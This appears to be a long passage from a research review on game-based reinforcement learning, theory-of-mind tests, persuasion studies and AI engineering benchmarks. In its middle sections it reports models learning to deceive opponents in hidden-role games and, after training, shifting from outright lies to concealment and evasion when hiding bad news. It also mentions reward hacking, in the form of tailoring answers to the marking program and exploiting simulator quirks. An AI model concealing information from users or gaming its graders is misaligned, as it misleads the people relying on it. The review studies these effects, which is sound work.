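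Yang Yue and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2025 and found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. Hwang and colleagues see their chess results as further support for this finding. They think reinforcement learning works well in mathematics but fails in chess because pretraining includes a lot of mathematics and very little chess.

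AlphaZero showed that reinforcement learning can create a skill from nothing, but it played 44 million games of chess, while Hwang's models trained on 19,200 positions. The disagreement is therefore about what reinforcement learning does with the amounts of training that these experiments use.

If training mostly brings out existing skills, transfer from games to mathematics is easier to explain. Both use habits the model has already encountered in pretraining, such as working through cases and checking the result, and rewarding a habit in one domain makes it more common in others. Transfer would also be limited, because training on games could lead a model to apply what it knows about turbines more carefully but couldn't teach it how a particular alloy behaves at 1,000°C.

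The variety of training may also matter. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework that van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026, predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. For example, if a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one game, a trick that works only in that game and a habit that works in every game can both earn rewards in all 1,000 rounds. If it trains for 100 rounds on each of ten games, the trick can earn rewards in only 100 rounds, while the habit can still earn them in all 1,000. The habit might be careful reasoning, but it might also be tailoring answers to whatever program marks them.

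The game experiments offer only weak evidence on this point. With the same number of training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on the reasoning benchmarks after training on all three *SPIRAL* games and 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone. The difference is in the predicted direction, but three small games are not very varied.

All the models in these experiments had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The largest gains from games were in base models, so a leading model that has already had extensive training in reasoning might gain almost nothing. But a larger model also knows more, so training may have more to bring out. Nearly all the tests of transfer were closed problems with short answers. None required a model to design a machine or negotiate with a person, and models this small would probably have done both badly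 with or without the training.

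## Social reasoning in language models

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand other minds. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved. Children usually begin to get this right at about age four. In second-order versions, the child is asked what one person believes about another person's belief, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

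Recent language models do well on standard false-belief tests. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave these tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, and found one mistake, on a second-order question. But the written reasoning of some models identified the problem as a classic false-belief test, so they may have relied partly on memorised answers. Every model they tested failed an altered question in which a boy leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and someone moves it to a suitcase in the same room. Claude gave the textbook answer, that the boy would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong, presumably because he would see the flower as soon as he walked in.

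Even a well-designed story question specifies which belief matters and includes all the relevant facts, and no one reacts to the model's answer. Someone negotiating with a supplier has to notice that the supplier's beliefs matter, keep track of them as they change, and avoid giving too much away.

### Live games between models

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested these live skills with 22 games, from rock-paper-scissors to Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The rules decide who wins, so no person or language model has to judge the conversation. Ten models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to GPT-5-mini, played one another.

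One of the games, Chameleon, shows that a model can do well at one point in a conversation and badly at the next. Everyone except the Chameleon knows a secret word. Each player gives a clue, then the players discuss who the Chameleon might be and vote. A Chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the word. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as their clue, but GPT-5-mini named it during the discussion in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players gave clues such as "scrum" and "lineout", and then one of them told the whole table that the clues all pointed to rugby. Caught Chameleons guessed the word 63% of the time when a player had named it, compared with 15% when nobody had.

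The prompt listed the Chameleon among the players in the discussion but included no warning to the others that the Chameleon could read their messages, though few people would need one.

He, Zhou and Sap also compared the models' game ratings with their scores on ordinary benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, while ToMBench and FANToM test whether a model can tell what characters in a story or conversation know and believe. The table gives the rank correlations.

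| Games | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games, such as Werewolf | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Simple strategic games, such as rock-paper-scissors | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic games, such as bargaining | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

Models that know more therefore tend to be better at finding or hiding werewolves, but apparently not at bargaining. The correlations for hidden-role games are much higher than the 0.29 that Bryan and Mayer found in humans between reasoning about people and reasoning about things. As with other benchmarks, though, much of the correlation may come from comparing very small models with much larger ones.

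With only ten models, both correlations are also very uncertain. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.81, and from about −0.66 to 0.60 for the correlation of −0.05. The economic games could therefore have a fairly strong link with knowledge that this sample missed. Their rating is also noisy because it is based on just two games. Its reliability was 0.68 when He, Zhou and Sap compared random halves of the data. That much noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.8 × √0.68, or 0.66, so noise alone can't explain a result near zero.

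*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses a larger dataset, covering 57 models and about 38,000 matches in 30 two-player games, including some matches against people. It separates a model's ability to finish a game without timing out or making repeated invalid moves from its ability to win the games it finishes. This distinction is useful because a model that forfeits every negotiation may have a formatting problem rather than a social one.

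### Why the weakest model sometimes wins

Qwen3-1.7B came last overall in SocialGym but first in three games. One of them was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to get bags of goods past a sheriff, who can inspect a bag or accept a bribe to let it through. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time, so a bribe was a strong hint. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o inspected those bags less often than others.

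Taking the bribe earned the sheriff 3.96 gold on average, compared with 3.16 for an inspection. But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the sheriff, and the game ranks players by their gold. GPT-5-mini made a similar choice in the bargaining game, where it accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half. Each of these deals gave its opponent the larger share, although GPT-5-mini still ended up with more than it would have had from no deal.

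A company buying parts would usually want the best deal for itself and care little whether the supplier did even better. By that standard, GPT-5-mini played sensibly and lost because of the scoring. The near-zero correlations for economic games may therefore show only that the models had the wrong goal for the game, rather than that knowledgeable models negotiate badly.

Qwen3-1.7B also showed no general skill at detecting deception. As a villager in Werewolf, it cast 16% of its votes for a werewolf, compared with 43% expected from random voting and 77% for GPT-5-mini.

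The stronger models were also uneven within a single game. In Resistance, a team tries to keep hidden spies off its missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the Resistance side, at 1296 Elo, but a middling 1076 as a spy. Detecting deception and practising it were partly separate skills. A single rating for the game would not have shown the difference.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf on Game Arena

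Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle run Game Arena, where larger models compete at chess and social games. Each pair of models plays over a hundred matches, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reported in February that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf.

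If ten models' rankings in chess and Werewolf were unrelated, the chance of the same two models leading both would be 1 in 45. The same two did lead both, which is some evidence that the skills go together, but both models come from Google and share much of their training. Anything Google did to improve its models at both games would produce the same result, whether or not chess skill helps with Werewolf.

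The poker results are less clear. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* put the same two models at the top of all the rankings, but Kelly announced that the final poker leaderboard would not appear for another two days. In a separate test, Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 narrowly beat Gemini 3 Flash to first place. The same models seem to do well at all three games, in a slightly different order.

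Developers have since replaced all of these models. The leaderboards also rank models against each other, so first place at Werewolf doesn't establish how well a model would do against good human players. In November, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) proposed a way to keep such rankings current by spending most matches on pairs of models whose order is still uncertain. This reduced the number of matches by about 62% in a suite of ten games. The method also rates each game on several dimensions of skill, which should make it easier to see when a collection of "social" games mostly tests planning.

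### Whether reasoning models understand people better

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, and much of this training uses mathematics and code. Comparing these models with models from the same family that answer directly is therefore a rough test of whether training on such closed problems helps with theory of mind.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on three benchmarks. HiToM has stories with up to four levels of nested belief, ToMATO has conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning, then with reasoning.

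| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |

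In every comparison, reasoning raised scores on ToMBench and lowered them on ToMATO. On HiToM it produced both large gains and large losses. The Qwen3 rows best isolate the effect of reasoning, because the same network answered with and without it. Small differences mean little, since Qwen3-32B without reasoning scored 58.6% on HiToM in one of Gong and colleagues' experiments and 52.5% in another.

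Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning itself lowers accuracy. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were mostly very long, most often 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

The limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Where the settings allowed, Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. R1's errors peak close to that limit, so many of those answers may have been unfinished. Cutting off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. This could be because long reasoning leads models astray, or because the model had been running out of tokens before it answered.

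Removing the multiple-choice options raised R1's score on HiToM from 54.9% to 69.1%, but lowered the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning by about 5 points. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often tried to justify one of the options instead of working out what each character knew. This weakness may matter less in real conversations, where nobody supplies answer options.

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by looking at robustness, or whether a model still answers correctly when someone changes the wording or adds a misleading detail. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With its reasoning switched off, Claude replied that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself. Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without over 14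 altered questions. It answered all the unaltered Sally-Anne tests correctly both with and without reasoning.

These results are compatible because reasoning can help a model avoid being misled by a label, but it also creates more opportunities to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Which effect is larger depends on the questions, the model and how long it reasons. An average can hide both effects. On HiToM's fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B got 107 right with reasoning and 97 without, but it got only 58 questions right both ways.

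De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models better at finding answers they could already reach, and doubt that it adds a new form of theory of mind. Their sample is small, but Yang Yue's team came to a similar view of reinforcement learning in mathematics. If they are right, more training on proofs should make a model more careful when working out what someone knows, without teaching it much about how people think.

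### Training on social games

Training directly on social games produces larger gains. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on three hidden-role games from SocialGym (Werewolves, Undercover and Insider) and held out three others (Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon). They first fine-tuned each model on the winning sides' turns from 292 games played by stronger models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model took one seat on a team against Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger opponent. It played each starting position eight times and was rewarded for winning.

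Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 56.7% to 81.1% on the trained games and from 39.7% to 54.4% on the held-out ones. The transfer ratio is therefore 14.7 / 24.4, or 0.60, which is higher than most of the ratios for Snake and rotated objects. The other runs had weaker results. The table gives all gains in percentage points over the fine-tuned model.

| Model and run | Gain on trained games | Gain on held-out games | Transfer ratio |
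|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, main run | 24.4 | 14.7 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, main run with a third more training | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, rerun | 24.7 | −1.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of ten lighter runs | 18.3 | 6.1 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.8 | 7.3 | 0.35 |

The rerun used the same recipe as the main run and did just as well on the trained games. Its win rate on the held-out games reached 51.4% early in training, then fell to 38.1%, slightly below where it started. With 360 test games, luck would typically move a win rate by less than 3 points. It can't explain the 16-point gap between the two runs, so they must have learned different things.

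He, Li and colleagues reported the main run at the point in training where it did best on the held-out games, so 0.60 is optimistic. They tested the ten lighter runs at a fixed point, and all ten scored higher than the fine-tuned model on the held-out games. The average ratio for those ten runs, 0.33, is probably a better guide to what this kind of training does.

The difference between the 1.7B and 4B models also depends on the baseline. Fine-tuning had already raised the 1.7B model's held-out win rate from 19.7% to 32.5%, perhaps by correcting badly formatted answers, but had barely changed the 4B model's. With the untrained models as the baseline, the ratio is 0.33 for both.

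Part of the skill was specific to the opponent. Qwen3-4B gained 24.4 points on the trained games, but only 10.8 when it played against Qwen3.8-27B, a model that never appeared in training. Those gains came entirely from the majority side, such as the villagers, where its win rate across all six games rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. Its win rate on the hidden side stayed at 37.5%. The model had apparently learned to fool Gemma in ways that did not work on Qwen3.8-27B.

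The villagers' progress looks more general. They voted together more often and shared what they knew sooner, and in the held-out games the share of majority votes that went to a hidden player rose from 47% to 64%. But models also began to copy one another's speeches, and with further training their play in the held-out games became strange, as when one Chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese before guessing its own clue.

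Some of the model's habits from the games carried over to other settings. In dialogues where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, outright lies fell from 47% of conversations to 31% by the end of reinforcement learning, while concealment and evasive answers rose from 27% to 45%. The model had also moved away from claims that others could disprove in the games. The share of fully truthful answers did not change significantly, so a social skill transferred without making the model more honest.

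The models improved much less at other social games. Across 17 competitive SocialGym games, the 4B model gained 42 Elo points, which raises its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 56%. Nearly all of that gain came from hidden-role games. The 1.7B and 32B models improved at bargaining, but performance in bluffing and simple strategic games did not change significantly at any model size. The improvement is mostly near transfer, since Spyfall has a lot in common with Undercover.

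Written advice carries over to other games even less well. He, Zhou and Sap had GPT-5-mini play against itself, study the results and write a playbook to read before later games. A playbook written from the same game raised its rating by 51 Elo points on average. One written from other hidden-role games made no clear difference to GPT-5-mini's rating and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 45 points.

He, Li and colleagues describe similar limits in two related studies. Sarangi and Salam (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on false-belief questions. The models improved on questions like those in training, but not when the structure of the task changed. Hua and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on six kinds of two-party negotiation and coordination, such as haggling over a price and scheduling a meeting. Training on one kind helped most with others that had a similar structure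 of interaction, roughly as Thorndike would have predicted.

### From social games to mathematics and back

Social skill could also help with closed problems. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models by self-play on three conversational games. In one, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In another, they trade resources, and in the third, they split a sum of money.

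Self-play is harder in open conversation than in tic-tac-toe. In the negotiation game, ordinary self-play taught the model the rules and kept raising its reward, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. The two copies of the model had settled into a routine, and almost every game ended the same way. Once every result R equals the recent average b, the adjusted result from *SPIRAL*, A = R − b, is zero and the model stops learning.

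The method that Wang and colleagues propose detects this and replaces b with:

(1 − λ) × long-run average + λV

Here λ rises towards 1 as results become uniform and training stalls. V is the model's highest past average if the game ended in the usual way, and its lowest if the game ended in an unusual way. The usual ending then gets less credit and a rare win gets more, which pushes the model to try something new. The method raised the 4B model's win rate at negotiation to 32%, compared with 17% to 21% for the other self-play methods.

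The trained models also improved on six mathematics tests, by an average of 5.8 points for both the 4B and 8B versions. Scores on two tests of science and general knowledge rose more, by 12.7 and 9.8 points. The models can't have learned any science from negotiating, so much of the improvement presumably came from better habits in answering questions, as in the *SPIRAL* experiments.

Comparing training methods gives more reason to doubt that social skill caused the gains. An 8B model trained with an older method won 15% of its negotiations and the model trained with the new method won 32%, but their averages on the eight benchmarks were nearly the same, at 40.5% and 41.2%.

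Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, tested transfer in both directions. They trained copies of the same model on mathematics, on tic-tac-toe or on Who's the Spy, a game of describing a secret word without giving it away. SocialIQA is a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations. These are the percentages for their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Mathematics | Who's the Spy | SocialIQA |
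|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 25 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics | 58.4 | 18 | 75.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 49.8 | 33 | 76.4 |
| Who's the Spy | 55.6 | 37 | 74.9 |

Mathematics training made almost no difference to the model's performance on the social questions and may have made it worse at the social game. Training on the social game made just as little difference to its performance on SocialIQA. Training on tic-tac-toe seems to have helped with Who's the Spy, but each game score comes from only 100 rounds, so a difference of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

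The smaller model's large gains on SocialIQA are weak evidence of transfer. Mathematics training raised its score from 27.6% to 65.9%, and training on tic-tac-toe raised it to 64.1%. But each question has three options, so the untrained model was doing worse than random guessing. Almost any training would probably have taught it to answer in the expected form.

Lyu and colleagues also added games to mathematics training, which raised the 7B model's average on four general tests by about 5 points, from 52.5% to 57.4%. They report a starting average of 42.0%, which would make the gain about 15 points, but the four scores behind that figure average 52.5%. The gain is still worthwhile, though it came from both a mixture of games and a new way of scheduling the training.

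### Conversations with real people

Games between models don't test how well a model deals with people, which is what social skill is meant for. A model may do well against opponents that reason and write much as it does but still misjudge a person who is tired, suspicious or bored.

The best evidence on social skill in language models is about persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) tested 900 people in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human debater. GPT-4 was far below expert level at mathematics, so a model doesn't need superhuman skill at closed problems to match ordinary people at persuasion.

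In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the person mattered less. This is fairly strong evidence for Epoch AI's contingent explanation, at least for persuasion, because training and prompting aimed at the skill did more than general capability.

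The most persuasive models in that study worked mainly by packing their messages with information, and they also tended to be less accurate. This method required little understanding of the individual they were talking to. Similarly, Pluribus learned to bluff without studying its opponents. Personal facts did matter in the GPT-4 debates, but the later study was many times larger and covered 707 issues.

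Models can also pass for people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt described a character to play, but only 36% of the time without that description. The model could evidently imitate a convincing person but needed someone to tell it what kind of person to imitate.

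*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested emotional support by assigning 210 adults either to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average in the chatbot group, much more than on the waiting list. Experts wrote therapy dialogues to train the model, and staff monitored its conversations. The trial therefore supports the idea that developers can build a social skill by working on it directly. But because the waiting list offered no other activity, the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's skill from the benefit of having something to do and someone checking in. Studies of chess lessons have the same problem when the comparison group gets no new activity.

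None of these people had much to lose by agreeing with the model, but a supplier does, and may lie, stall or walk away to avoid that loss. Cicero's opponents in Diplomacy had a similar reason to resist, and Cicero was much better at planning against them than at persuading them.

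## Engineering and open-ended research by language models

In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an AI that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which settled a decades-old question. The same month, the company reported that its agents (language models that work through a task using tools) failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Weak social skills don't explain the contrast, since neither kind of work involves much interaction with people. They do differ in that engineering and research are partly open-ended, whereas a proof is a closed problem.

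### Designing circuits, parts and rockets

Most engineering benchmarks test the part of design that software can check. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems*, which Nathaniel Pinckney and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia published in 2025, has 783 problems in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Experienced hardware engineers wrote the problems. When a model writes a circuit, a simulator runs it on test inputs and checks the outputs. No model got more than 34% of the code-writing problems right on the first attempt. Models had particular trouble reusing existing circuits and testing them, both large parts of a chip engineer's job.

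*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), by Xingang Guo and colleagues, tested language models on design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, load-bearing structures and analogue circuits. The model has to produce a design that meets a list of requirements, and software tests the design, often by simulation. The models of the time failed most of the tasks. CadEval, the computer-aided design test among Epoch AI's benchmarks, asks for code that produces a solid object from a written description, and software compares the object's shape with a reference. This comparison can detect a hole in the wrong place on a bracket, but not whether a machinist could drill the hole.

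Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The tests would have the same gap even with newer models. Engineers made their judgments in advance, when they wrote the requirements, and nobody had to decide whether those requirements were sensible or whether they would pay to build the result.

In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds connected language models to a simulator and had them design high-powered rockets for two tasks, reaching a target altitude and landing at a chosen point. Leading models knew a lot about rocketry but made poor use of the simulation results to improve their designs, and their performance levelled off below that of human experts. Simonds then trained a model with only 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using the simulator's score as the reward, and it outperformed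 both the leading models and the experts. The rockets flew only in simulation, so some of the trained model's advantage may have come from learning the simulator's quirks.

In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the company's podcast that its models had helped to design the AI chip it was developing with Broadcom by finding ways to shrink components that people had already optimised. Software can measure a component's area, but OpenAI's engineers also reviewed the changes. By his account, they recognised the ideas as ones on their own lists that they would have needed another month to reach. This resembles AlphaEvolve's circuit simplification, which Google's design software also found later. In both cases the models saved time on a well-defined part of the job, after people had decided what the chip was for and what each component had to do.

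### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Software has the same gap between what tests check and what engineers want. In August 2025, METR reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to use as it stood. Some lacked adequate tests or documentation, and others were badly written. Engineers who maintain the code for years care about all of this, but the tests checked only whether it worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now a very old model, but the study is still a useful warning about scores that come entirely from automatic tests.

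OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If success fell with task length at the rate METR usually finds, the serving-code tasks would have to take people about 16 times as long as the monitoring tasks to produce that gap.

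A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain the failures. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026), a reporter for the technology site TechRadar.

The 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. They may keep back the ones they expect an agent to get wrong, which would make the agents look better, or hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also ask for experiments that nobody could have got to work. People fail at benchmark tasks too, and ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account would raise METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%.

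In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that benchmarks badly mislead people about real work. He uses Epoch AI's capability index to extrapolate METR's time horizons to the best models of September 2026, and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success. He calculates that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's agents on the company's own work and 177 times the figure for Google's. The table shows the task lengths these ratios imply. The second row converts METR's November estimate for the best public models, 27 hours at 50% success, using the usual slope of 0.6.

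| Estimate | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks | 26.7 hours |
| METR's November estimate, converted | 5.4 hours |
| OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's work | 12 minutes |
| Google's agents on Google's work | 9 minutes |

Much of the 133-fold gap therefore comes from the extrapolation. OpenAI's agents are behind the converted METR figure by a factor of about 27, and Naam's ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models on both sides. A 30-fold gap is still very large, and it is good evidence that a model with a time horizon of a day can't simply take over a day of a researcher's work.

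Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests otherwise. It rose from 23% to 46%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.85. On METR's slope, that equals 1.75 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to the rate on benchmarks. This comparison is rough, because the kinds of task may have changed, but it suggests that agents can be far worse at real work than at benchmarks while improving at a similar pace on both.

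### METR's November update

METR now measures time horizons on a harder set of tasks. It enlarged its suite by 34% in January 2026, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people much longer, as well as more open-ended ones. On the largely software-based tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The 27-hour figure applies to new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

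Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. In one task, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. In another, a model rates philosophical arguments, and models are still worse at this than people. METR has used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to test individual models, including Claude Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)).

Models have evidently improved at the evaluation-design task, but it would be premature to rely on them for it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The same article quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Kinniment and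 colleagues likewise report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR's ratings are compatible with its staff's judgment if the bar was lower than usefulness. A design could be competent, for instance, without being better than anything METR already had.

It is also hard to say how fast they are improving. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" cannot be expressed as a doubling time, and each score depends on the opinions of a few researchers. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

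METR has seen a similar contrast in pre-release tests of Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Researchers make these choices early in a project, and good coding afterwards can't make up for poor ones.

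In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set test score as fast as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

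### Choosing between research ideas

A researcher who picks a poor project can waste months, even if they carry it out well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell better projects from worse ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements, revised their scores and reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers' preferences were strong, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better.

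Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, luck could easily move the model's score by 10 points in either direction, so it is hard to be sure that it did better than guessing. It probably did worse than people, even on pairs chosen because the researchers had clear preferences.

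A model can agree with experts and still be wrong. In an earlier study involving more than 100 natural language processing researchers, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, describes a follow-up in which ideas were randomly assigned to 43 researchers. Each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

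The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The reviewers had overrated the model's proposals, which is a reason for caution about any benchmark that treats experts' first impressions as the correct answer. Newer models may well have better ideas, but finding out takes another few thousand hours of work, whereas a proof checker can check a new proof the same day.

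### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether progress had sped up since 2023. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date. Epoch AI compared them by fitting each curve to the earlier results and checking how well it predicted the next six months, then repeating this with more of the data.

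Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

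The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models must write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restrictive conditions. Alternatively, the data may be too thin to reveal an acceleration, since they include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

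The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest and can check answers automatically. They also overlap, because the capability index includes mathematics and coding benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. But none of the four measures covers open-ended work, so the study doesn't show that progress there has been slow.

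### Lack of feedback or lack of context

One explanation for the gap is that developers can't easily reward good work when no automatic check exists. The rocket experiment supports this, since a small model scored below the experts at first but above them after training on the simulator's score. METR's results also support it, since models do best on the tasks with checkable answers.

An automatic check doesn't help by itself, however. Software can score WeirdML, yet progress on it did not speed up. OpenAI's engineers can presumably test whether serving code gives correct outputs and how fast it runs, but agents failed at three quarters of those tasks. A check seems to help mainly when the developer trains on similar tasks, and practice on a broad range of checkable tasks carries over only partly. This fits the game experiments, where training helped most with games of the same kind.

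The other explanation is that models lack context. A researcher who has spent three years at a company knows which parts of the code are fragile, which experiments have already failed and what the boss means by a vague instruction. Serving code probably depends heavily on this knowledge, because it has to fit the company's own hardware and software. Lack of context slows people down too. METR's engineers did some of their everyday tasks about ten times faster than skilled outsiders who didn't know the code. If a model's benchmark score reflects its skill at self-contained tasks, a 30-fold drop on real work may have more to do with starting every job as a newcomer than with its intelligence.

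Missing context is a weaker explanation for the results on research ideas. The proposals and philosophical arguments are short texts, and the models could read everything that the human judges read. The researchers did have years of experience watching promising projects fail, but that experience is itself a kind of feedback, which arrives slowly and without a clear score. The two explanations are therefore harder to separate for judgement than for a task like serving code.

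An experiment could test whether agents lack context or skill by giving them a company's internal documents and records of past projects, then repeating the same tasks without further training. If context is the main problem, their success rate should rise immediately. If it barely changes, the models probably lack a skill that they need to practise. Giving the tasks to good engineers from outside the company would also help. An agent that does as well as they do does not lack engineering ability, even if it is less useful than the company's own staff.

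### Whether the gap is closing

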